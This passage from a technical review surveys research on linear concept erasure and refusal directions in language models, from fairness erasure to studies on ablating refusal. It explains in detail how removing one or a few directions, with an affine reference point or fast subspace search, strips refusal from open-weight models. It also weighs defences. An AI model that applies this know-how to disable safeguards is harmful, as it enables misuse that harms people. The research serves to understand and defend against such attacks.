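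Belrose and colleagues responded by erasing at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They compute and apply the map for the first layer, then compute the map for the second layer from the changed representations, and so on. They used it to remove linear information about parts of speech from seven language models and measured how well the models could still predict text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The figure for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

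So linear erasure can greatly affect a model's behaviour, even though it doesn't guarantee that nonlinear readers can't recover the erased information. Some of that effect was probably unintended damage. An older erasure method that does not adjust for correlations raised the same model's figure to 3.24, which is worse than predicting text from word frequencies alone (2.90). Belrose and colleagues concluded that the older method damages other useful information and would have made the model appear to depend on parts of speech more than it does.

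Linear erasure can leave nonlinear information behind. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore compares methods at equal levels of linear leakage and reports nonlinear leakage separately, so that readers do not mistake the results for complete removal.

### What a yes-or-no classifier can reveal

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether linear erasure is safe when only a linear classifier comes after it. The paper considers log-linear models, which compute linear scores and convert them into probabilities. Suppose an engineer removes gender from a set of representations and trains a log-linear model on them to predict whether a text is positive or negative. The question is whether someone who sees only the model's answers could learn anything about gender.

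If the model can give only two answers, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the answers reveal no more than a linear reader could already get from the representation. Someone who sees only a yes or a no has just four strategies for guessing the gender:

- guess "woman" for yes and "man" for no;
- guess the reverse;
- always guess "woman";
- always guess "man".

Each strategy, combined with the classifier, compares one weighted sum of the original representation's features with one threshold, so the combination is a linear predictor. If no linear predictor can extract any information about gender from the representation, the answers contain none either.

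The theorem requires both the attribute and the answer to have only two values. The representation must also be guarded against predictors that apply a threshold and then output one of two fixed probabilities, such as 90% or 10%. Equal group means do not guarantee this. In the worked example, the groups have identical means, but a hiring classifier that accepts anyone with *y* greater than 2 would accept half of group 1 and nobody from group 0. The theorem doesn't apply there, because a thresholded predictor can already tell the groups apart better than chance.

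Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version in terms of accuracy. If the groups are equally large and no linear reader's accuracy exceeds chance by more than *ε*, then the rates at which any two-answer linear classifier outputs yes for the two groups differ by at most 2*ε*. This is essentially Madras and colleagues' argument, restricted to linear readers. In the worked example, the best linear reader has 75% accuracy, so *ε* is 0.25. The hiring classifier's yes rates differ by 0.5, which equals the 2*ε* limit.

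To measure how much gender information leaks in practice, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of the biographies with a linear method that approximates guardedness. They then trained classifiers to choose between two professions, for 15 randomly chosen pairs. The classifiers' predictions contained much less information about gender than the original representations did. The erasure was imperfect, because classifiers trained specifically to leak gender leaked more than the ordinary ones, but their predictions still contained less information about gender than the original representations.

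### What a classifier with more answers can reveal

The protection disappears when a classifier can give more than two answers. In the earlier CV example, each representation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1, which match for women and differ for men. On a graph these form four clusters, with women in the upper right and lower left and men in the upper left and lower right. If the clusters are equally large, both groups have mean (0, 0), so the representations are linearly guarded.

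Now build a classifier with four answers, one for each quadrant. It gives each answer a linear score, using these weights:

| Answer | Weights | Score for a CV at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper right | *α*(1, 1) | 2*α* |
| Upper left | *α*(−1, 1) | 0 |
| Lower left | *α*(−1, −1) | −2*α* |
| Lower right | *α*(1, −1) | 0 |

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(answer *i*) = exp(score *i*) / sum of exp(score *j*) over all answers *j*.

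Because the exponential function grows so fast, the highest score gets most of the probability. A CV at (1, 1) gets the answer "upper right" with a probability of about 78% when *α* = 1 and about 99.5% when *α* = 3. By symmetry, the other three corners have the same probabilities of getting their own answers. With *α* = 3, anyone who sees the answers can therefore almost always recover gender by guessing "woman" for upper right or lower left and "man" for the other two.

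The four scores are linear, so their averages are the same for women and men, and the boundary between any two answers is a straight line. Picking the highest score is the nonlinear step. It requires several comparisons, which together can mark out regions that no single line could. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the same thing is possible whenever a set of lines (or planes, in more dimensions) divides the representations into regions that each contain only one group.

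They then checked whether real representations allow this. They linearly removed gender from BERT's representations of the biographies and trained classifiers on the result. The classifiers' answers had no fixed meaning and only had to reveal as much about gender as possible. Between four and eight possible answers were enough to recover gender almost completely. But these classifiers were designed to leak gender. There is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained to predict professions to arrange its answers this way, and in the two-answer experiments the ordinary classifiers leaked much less than the adversarial ones.

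### The output layer of a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the output layer computes a linear score for every token in the vocabulary from the last representation, then applies a softmax. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that a concept erased just before this layer may still affect the output, because the softmax isn't linear and the layer chooses among many thousands of tokens, when their counterexample needed only four. Some earlier researchers had argued that such erasure would prevent any effect, since they took the layer to be linear.

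In the worked example, suppose that tokens A, B and C have scores of *y* − 2, 0 and −*y* − 2, and that all other tokens score much lower.

| *y* | Group | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 1 | C |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 | A |

The average score of each token is the same in both groups: −2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. But B is always the most likely token for group 0 and never for group 1. If group 1 were harmful requests and group 0 harmless ones, A and C might each begin a refusal, and B a helpful answer. A model that always chose the most likely token would then refuse every harmful request and no harmless one, even though the two groups had equal mean representations.

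This shows that an output layer could still use a concept after linear erasure, but not how often one does. The output layer learned its weights before the erasure, and nothing in training would have pushed them towards an arrangement like the one above. Researchers have to measure the outputs of real models to find out how much the concept still affects them.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measured how much information about several concepts, including whether a verb is singular or plural, remained after erasure. They applied Belrose and colleagues' method to the representations that feed the output layer, then calculated the remaining information from the models' own probabilities for the next word, such as "walks" or "walk". A score of 1 would mean that erasure had removed all the information about the concept. For singular and plural verbs,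 the score was 0.78 in GPT-2 large and 0.76 in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It was 0.57 for grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2. For opinions about particular aspects of a restaurant, such as its food or noise, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.84. The average over all the tests was 0.64.

By this measure, about a third of the information was still affecting the models' predictions on average. That doesn't prove the softmax was recovering it as Ravfogel and colleagues described. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the models encoded the concepts nonlinearly or whether the erasure method had picked a slightly wrong direction because other features correlate with the concept. The models are also small by current standards, and none of the concepts resembles refusal.

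The erased direction still controlled the models' behaviour, even though information remained after erasure. For verbs, Guerner and colleagues replaced each representation's component along that one direction with the component from a singular or plural context. Both models then preferred the verb form the researchers had chosen almost as reliably as they had originally preferred the grammatically correct one.

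## The view that refusal can stop working while the information remains

A fairness engineer has to prevent every possible method of recovering the protected attribute, but an attacker who wants a model to stop refusing only has to keep the model's later layers from using the information that triggers refusal. On this view, the fairness experiments give little reason to think refusal is hard to remove, because the attack can succeed even if that information stays in the model.

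### One reader instead of every reader

Unlike a newly trained probe, the later layers can't adapt to the change, because their parameters are already fixed. In the earlier experiment on biographies, much of the unfairness that linear erasure removed came back only when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations. An attacker has no reason to retrain the later layers in this way.

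In the four-point example from the previous section, erasure can either stop refusal or leave it intact, depending on which number the network uses. Suppose group 1 contains harmful requests and group 0 harmless ones. Network A refuses when the first number is positive. Network B refuses when the second number is above 2 or below −2. Before erasure, both networks refuse the two harmful requests and answer the two harmless ones. Erasure then sets the first number to zero.

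| Request | Before erasure | After erasure | Network A now | Network B now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | Answers | Refuses |

Erasure ends refusal in network A and changes nothing in network B, even though the erased representations are identical and a nonlinear probe can still identify every harmful request in both. The probe's score therefore doesn't show whether refusal still works. The 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied behaved more like network A, since removing one direction mostly ended refusal.

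### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Researchers who study grammar in language models had already run into this problem. Many trained a probe for a property such as part of speech and took a high score as a sign that the model relied on it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing this by removing the property and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They applied iterative nullspace projection to BERT's final representations and used the unchanged output layer to predict the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

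| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

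A probe detected the starts of phrases far better than chance, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal hurt prediction. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. In a harder version with those words hidden, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively.

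The large losses at the bottom of the table are less reliable, because the method removes hundreds of directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. For grammatical role, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. With the exact method of linear erasure, accuracy fell only to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after random removal. So BERT does seem to use grammatical roles, but much less than the original figure suggested.

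The phrase results don't have this weakness, since a method that removes too much should exaggerate the loss. But the method removes only linear information, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, so finding no damage could also mean that the network, like network B, uses the property nonlinearly.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The ideal model for an attacker would recognise harmful requests in one place and decide whether to refuse them in another. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a split. They compared a model's representations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the standard markers that close the user's turn. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

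The model's representations of harmful requests it accepted lay closer to those of refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. The representations thus grouped requests by how harmful they were at the end of the request, and by what the model was about to do at the end of the prompt. The difference between group averages gives a direction at each point. In Llama 2, the cosine between these two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles.

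Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In one example from their conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", although a direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer toward "Certainly".

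A reader of Zhao and colleagues' blog post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may only produce words typical of refusals, and left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining. If they don't, the target is even narrower than the word "refusal" implies.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models retrained to accept harmful requests, and found that the harmfulness signal had hardly changed. They used the signal to build a detector. On a Qwen2 model, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But like any external filter, the detector offers no protection once someone has a copy of an open-weight model.

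### What survives when refusal is gone

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for the harmfulness signal in small published models from which others had already removed the refusal direction. The study compared them with the ordinary chat versions and the versions from before chat training, 12 models in all. For each model, it fitted a linear reader to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and measured the chance that the reader scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.98, and the models without the refusal direction were within 0.003 of the ordinary chat versions.

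More information survives in these models than in the fairness experiments. After linear erasure of gender, only a nonlinear classifier could find the remaining traces, whereas a linear classifier could still recognise nearly all the harmful requests in these models. An attacker can evidently stop refusal without achieving even linear guardedness.

Geometry helps to explain how refusal can stop working while the information remains. Llorente-Saguer measured one harm direction over the words of the request and another at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction. The two were about 73° apart. At that angle, removing either direction from the other leaves sin 73°, or about 96%, of the other's length. In the models tested, at least 89% remained.

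In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the behaviour and representations of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after removing a single direction. Newly trained probes tested whether the representations still held moral content, and 48 scenarios tested whether the models could still judge right from wrong.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Probe accuracy for moral content | Correct moral judgments |
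|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 57.5% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 88% → 81% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90% → 47.5% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 60% |

In OLMo and Qwen, refusal disappeared and moral judgments changed no more than they did after random removals, as the one-reader argument predicts. The moral judgments are better evidence than the probe scores that the models kept their knowledge. The probes looked for moral content in general and didn't have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although Llorente-Saguer's results cover that distinction for smaller models. The probes were also an easy test. In OLMo, a probe for moral content scored 100% at every stage of training that Reblitz-Richardson checked, so a model could be considerably damaged and still get a perfect score.

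### How little refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal in OLMo depends on only a small part of what the model knows about right and wrong. The main evidence comes from 42 pairs of closely matched requests that the model judged differently on moral grounds. In a typical pair, one request might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's representation of one request into its processing of the other, then measured how far this moved two internal signals, one for refusal and one for moral judgment.

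Copying everything gives the full effect on each signal. The experiment then limited the copying to a few directions that carry moral content, and gradually added more.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Adding more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. About three quarters of what moved the refusal signal lay outside the moral directions. A single harm direction alone produced 33% of the refusal effect.

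OLMo's training history fits this account. Its developers publish intermediate versions of the model, which let Reblitz-Richardson track the directions during training. The moral directions had settled by the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. Later training seems to have built refusal largely from scratch, as a small addition to a model that already had the moral knowledge. If so, removing refusal would leave that knowledge intact.

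The copying experiment covers one model and few pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between refusal and judgment includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs. The levelling off appeared again in a second set of pairs, though less clearly.

### Refusal without attention

All the models so far are transformers, which use attention to let each token draw directly on earlier ones. A state-space model instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether the state-space model Falcon-Mamba represents refusal in the same way as Llama 3.1.

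Bosco and Srinivasan looked for a rotation to align the two models' representations of the same prompts. A rotation turns a set of points without stretching or bending it, so it has little freedom to create a match that isn't there. After the rotation, a harm probe trained on Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba almost perfectly, even when the prompts had matching wording. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the probe did worse than chance. They also transferred refusal directions from one model to another. Removing a transferred direction weakened refusal about as much as removing the model's own direction, and removing random directions had a much smaller effect.

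Falcon-Mamba also contained information about harm in places that didn't control refusal. One internal quantity, which sets how much each token changes the running summary, identified harmful prompts with a score of 0.95 on the scale that Llorente-Saguer used, but Bosco and Srinivasan concluded that it was only a readout. Their trained harm detector used a direction that was good at recognising harm, but amplifying that direction did not control refusal. So the gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses isn't limited to transformers.

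### Where the argument is weaker

The one-reader argument shows that refusal can fail while the information remains, but not that this always happens. Llama 3.1 is the clearest counterexample. Removing one direction only halved its refusals and lowered its moral judgment score from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left the score at about 75%. A weaker version of the change lowered the score by 8 points without changing refusal. An attacker who wants a capable model would care about this loss.

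Reblitz-Richardson repeated the copying experiment on Llama and found that moral content produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Refusal that depends on this much of a model's knowledge may be harder to remove without damaging that knowledge. The comparison covers very few models, which differ in their training data and much else. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the link is general.

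Later layers can also compensate for a change to an earlier layer, even though their parameters are fixed. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's refusal direction at only one layer, refusal became more common. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had refused. Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

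A developer can also change the reader before releasing the model. In the four-point example, further training could produce a network that refuses if either number indicates a harmful request, so erasing the first number would not stop it from refusing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried to make real models use more of the information they contain. They found that when a disguised request gets past a model's refusal, the model often detects the harmful content once it starts writing the answer, but continues anyway. They therefore trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests, both while the model processes the prompt and while it writes.

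The training reduced the average success rate of disguised requests by a factor of 4.7 in Llama 3.1 and 4.8 in Qwen 2.5, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. This shows that a network can learn to use information it previously didn't use. But Chua and colleagues considered only attackers who write prompts and explicitly excluded those who change the parameters. Someone with a copy of the model might be able to undo the new connection too.

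Their measurements also qualify the idea that harmfulness and refusal are separate. In Llama 3.1, the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and diverged only in the late ones, so changing one in the middle layers could easily affect the other.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also don't fit the simple picture well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing a single direction made all four models in the study comply with more harmful requests, but that refusal was harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models. Reblitz-Richardson tried removing three candidate directions from one of the four, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Removing the first reversed 4% of refusals, and removing the second reversed none. Removing the third ended 88% of them, but only because the model stopped producing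 coherent text.

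## The view that refusal is spread too widely for one direction to carry it

In the fairness experiments, gender survived early debiasing because word embeddings encoded it in many directions. Refusal may be spread out in the same way. If a model has several partly separate ways of refusing, an attacker who removes one direction will leave the others working. The attacker would then have to find every part, as fairness engineers do, and each further removal could damage the model's other abilities.

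### Cones of refusal directions

The usual way of finding a refusal direction, subtracting one average activation from another, gives a single direction for each layer and set of requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched instead for any direction that made the model more likely to refuse when added. Removing the direction also had to make the model answer harmful requests, while hardly changing its answers to harmless ones.

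They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. To build one, take *N* directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ at right angles to one another. The cone contains every combination

*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

in which no *λ* is negative and at least one is positive. With two directions this is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the space in the corner of a room. The definition excludes negative weights because they would work against refusal.

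To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and measured the effect of removing each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones were less reliable, since removing some of their directions had little effect. Bigger Qwen models supported bigger cones, perhaps because their representations are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest). In a small Gemma model, different directions from the same cone worked best on different requests, which suggests they affect different parts of the refusal process.

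Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, the model's representation also showed less of a second one at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other and the model's representation unchanged at every layer.

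Several directions came close to this condition and still affected refusal, though each was weaker than the ordinary refusal direction. In the small Gemma model, removing more of them together produced more harmful compliance, and removing four produced at least as much as removing the ordinary direction alone. Removing several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is the best evidence that refusal has separate parts. But it comes from one model with 2 billion parameters, and the search may have missed other parts because it used the same target answers for every direction.

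### One label has one mean difference

Wollschläger and colleagues found directions at right angles to the mean difference that control refusal, which may seem to conflict with the theory of linear erasure. A label with two values, such as harmful and harmless, has only one mean difference at a given layer, and once that direction is removed, no linear classifier can use what remains to predict the label. A direction at right angles to it has the same average score in both groups, so on its own it doesn't help a linear classifier predict the label.

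The explanation is that controlling an output differs from predicting a label. Suppose every harmful request has the representation (2, 1) and every harmless one has (0, 1). A later layer adds the two numbers, and the model refuses if the total is above 2.5.

| Change | Total for harmful | Total for harmless | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | Refuses harmful requests only |
| Set first number to 0 | 1 | 1 | Answers everything |
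| Set second number to 0 | 2 | 0 | Answers everything |
| Add 2 to second number | 5 | 3 | Refuses everything |

The mean difference is (2, 0). The second number is 1 for every request, so it can't be used to recognise harm. But removing it ends refusal and adding to it causes refusal, just as with the first number. Every mixture of the two with non-negative weights has the same effects, so this tiny network has a two-dimensional concept cone.

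A cone therefore shows which changes the later layers respond to, and says little about how many places hold information about harm. (Real models are less clear-cut. Wollschläger and colleagues removed each direction at every layer, and the mean difference varies between layers, so a direction at right angles to it in one layer may overlap with it in another.)

The example also shows why a cone does not help a defender. A redundant network would refuse if *either* number indicated harm. The network in the table refuses only if *both* do, so an attacker has two ways to break it instead of one. A cone in which removing any single direction ends refusal looks more like the network in the table. The independent directions are closer to redundancy, because removing one of them left much of the refusal in place.

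### Why the reference point matters

Setting the second number to 0 stops refusal in the example only because 0 is an abnormal value for it. Setting it to its usual value of 1 would change nothing. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that many experiments on refusal overlook this distinction. They measure how strongly a representation *x* expresses refusal as

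strength = *d*·(*x* − *x*₀) / (*d*·*d*),

where *d* is the refusal direction and *x*₀ is a reference point that counts as zero refusal. Ordinary removal assumes that *x*₀ is the list of all zeros, which makes the strength a linear function of *x*. With any other reference point the function is generally affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Marshall and colleagues use the mean representation of harmless requests.

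Suppose that harmless requests typically measure 5 along the refusal direction, counting from the zero vector, and harmful ones measure 8. Ordinary removal moves them all to 0, a value the later layers may never have received during training. The affine version moves them all to 5, which is normal for a harmless request.

Ordinary removal and the affine version both make the group means equal, so they are equally good by the standard of linear guardedness, but they can affect behaviour very differently. Marshall and colleagues tested the affine version on ten models. In one of them, a recurrent model without attention, ordinary removal produced gibberish, while the affine version produced coherent text. In preliminary tests, the more sophisticated erasure method from *LEACE* did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse.

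This complicates the case that refusal is spread widely. If removing a direction damages a model, refusal may be tied to the model's other abilities, or the edit may have pushed the representations to abnormal values. A defender who counts on such damage may find that it disappears when the edit uses a better reference point. The cone experiments used ordinary removal, so repeating them with a reference point would help show which directions the model normally relies on.

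### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned hate speech or crime, while others concerned incomplete questions, tasks the model could not perform, or questions that treated it as a person. Another kind was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests. For each kind, Joad and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the mean representation of benign requests.

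The directions for different kinds of refusal differed. In Gemma 2, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it was 0.92 for hate speech and crime and −0.06 for incomplete questions and mistaken refusals. Estimates of the same direction from different samples had an average cosine above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

The 11 directions are consistent with the argument about mean differences, because each kind of refusal is a separate label. A cosine of around 0.5 between two directions doesn't show that those kinds of refusal share a mechanism, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign requests. If the means of two kinds and the benign mean were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign mean to the other two would then be 60° apart, with a cosine of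 exactly 0.5, even if the two kinds had nothing special in common.

Adding the directions to the models' representations gives better evidence of a shared mechanism. Joad and colleagues found that adding any one of them made the models refuse more benign requests as well as more of the requests they should decline. At a moderate strength, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 44% to between 46% and 60% on requests it should decline, and from 26% to between 30% and 34% on benign requests, depending on which of the 11 directions was added. At high strength, nearly every direction made all three models refuse almost everything.

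The directions mainly changed the wording of refusals. In Gemma, the direction for impossible tasks produced refusals about the model's limitations, and the direction for inappropriate topics produced refusals about safety and ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama.

Joad and colleagues then removed a single direction derived from safety refusals. The table shows how often Gemma still refused requests that it had always refused before.

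| Kind of request | Still refused |
|---|---|
| Crime | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Professional advice | 6% |
| Incomplete questions | 34% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 45% |
| Tasks the model cannot perform | 45% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 45% |

Refusal clearly has components that this direction missed, but they are of little use to a defender. When the component for harmful requests failed, the others did not make the model refuse those requests. A model that still declines personal questions, such as what it had for breakfast, does not hinder an attacker who wants help with a crime.

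The choice of direction also made a large difference. In a separate test on a mixed set of requests, removing a direction based on any one kind reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. The best direction based on a mixture of kinds reversed 81%, although other mixtures did much worse. If a model still refuses after one removal, the direction may simply have been a poor choice, and a defender should not assume that there is no better one.

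### Refusals that turn into deflections

A model can also stop refusing without starting to help. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found that in Gemma 2, the direction for harmful requests was about 75° from the direction for requests about the model itself, such as a request to reveal its hidden instructions. They could still separate the two kinds of request when comparing them directly, so the difference did not depend on using the same ordinary questions as a baseline for both.

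They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a representation into thousands of simpler features, and switched off the features most associated with one kind of request. Another language model then classified each answer as an outright refusal, a deflection (changing the subject or framing without openly refusing) or neither.

| Requests | Features switched off | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
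|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful | Harm | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| About the model | None | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| About the model | Self-reference | 40% | 50% | 10% |

For questions about the model, most of the lost refusals became deflections, and the model disclosed hardly any more than before. A simple search for refusal phrases would have missed this, since by that measure refusal fell from 100% to 35%.

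Deflection could be a useful fallback for a defender, since an attacker gains nothing from an evasive answer. But it was much rarer for harmful requests, where most of the lost refusals were replaced by responses that neither refused nor deflected. When Khindkar and Povarova intervened in a later layer, the split was more even, with 15% of responses deflecting and 10% doing neither. Each figure comes from only 20 requests, so a single answer accounts for 5 points. The experiment also switched off a large set of features, so it does not show what removing one direction would do.

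### Refusal during reasoning

In an ordinary chat model, refusal depends heavily on the model's internal state just before it starts to answer. Reblitz-Richardson found that the representations at that point vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than elsewhere in the prompt. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought first, so many more points can affect whether it refuses.

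*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested whether the chain of thought affects refusal by generating several chains for each of 1,946 prompts and several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed more than answers from different chains, so the reasoning did affect whether the models refused. Among prompts where the chain made the most difference, whether a DeepSeek model would refuse was often fixed by the end of its first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

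The researchers then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The table shows what share of responses in a held-out test counted as refusals.

| Model | Before | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama, 8B) | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen, 7B) | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
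| Qwen3 (8B) | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Removing one direction eliminated most refusals in all four models. It worked less well on 24 prompts that every model had always refused. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on these prompts after the removal. Removing the prompt direction also left GPT-OSS-20B unable to finish about 40% of its responses to them. On harmless tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, the models typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores.

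The figures for GPT-OSS-20B conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's result that no single direction ended the model's refusals while keeping its output coherent. It isn't clear why, but the choice of direction also affected results within this study. On the 24 prompts, the DeepSeek model based on Llama scored 0.89 with one direction removed and 0.29 with the other removed.

The prompt and reasoning directions generally had low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models. Removing either one still had a large effect, so having more than one direction does not by itself make refusal redundant. Reconsidering a request many times is also weak protection against someone who changes the parameters, because the change applies at every step of the reasoning. The loss of ability is more promising for a defender, because an attacker could still remove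 refusal but would be left with a worse model.

But some of that loss may be avoidable. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the directions from their search reduced ordinary chat models' accuracy on a test of truthfulness about 40% less, on average, than removing the usual mean difference did.

### How far a single direction goes

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested most directly how widely refusal is spread, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, meaning that adding the directions causes refusal, removing them suppresses it, and using more brings little improvement. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both a Llama model and a small Qwen model. Different ways of choosing that direction often worked about equally well, which fits the finding that a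 cone contains many usable directions.

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Removing even five directions did not stop these general refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it made the answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on general ones.

General refusal is thus more widely spread, but an attacker can avoid it by leaving out the instruction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests occupy more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. This finding and the refusals that survived in Joad and colleagues' experiment suggest that the most widely spread refusals are often the ones an attacker cares least about. For harmful requests, Wang and colleagues' results agree with those of Arditi and colleagues.

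Some models may still need more than one removal, as Llama 3.1 did in Reblitz-Richardson's test, but finding more directions is not much of an obstacle. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, identified sets of several refusal directions in Qwen models within seconds.

The evidence from model parameters is more hopeful for defenders. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of selecting the 1% of a model's parameters most relevant to refusal. In four models, the two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their combined parameters, yet changing either set could make the model refuse. So there are many ways to install refusal, and a developer could in principle install several at once. Ordinary training does little to develop such backups, because one working route to refusal already produces the right answers. A developer who wants them would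 probably have to train the model with its main route disabled, so that it learns to refuse without it.

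## The view that refusal can be hidden from those who would remove it

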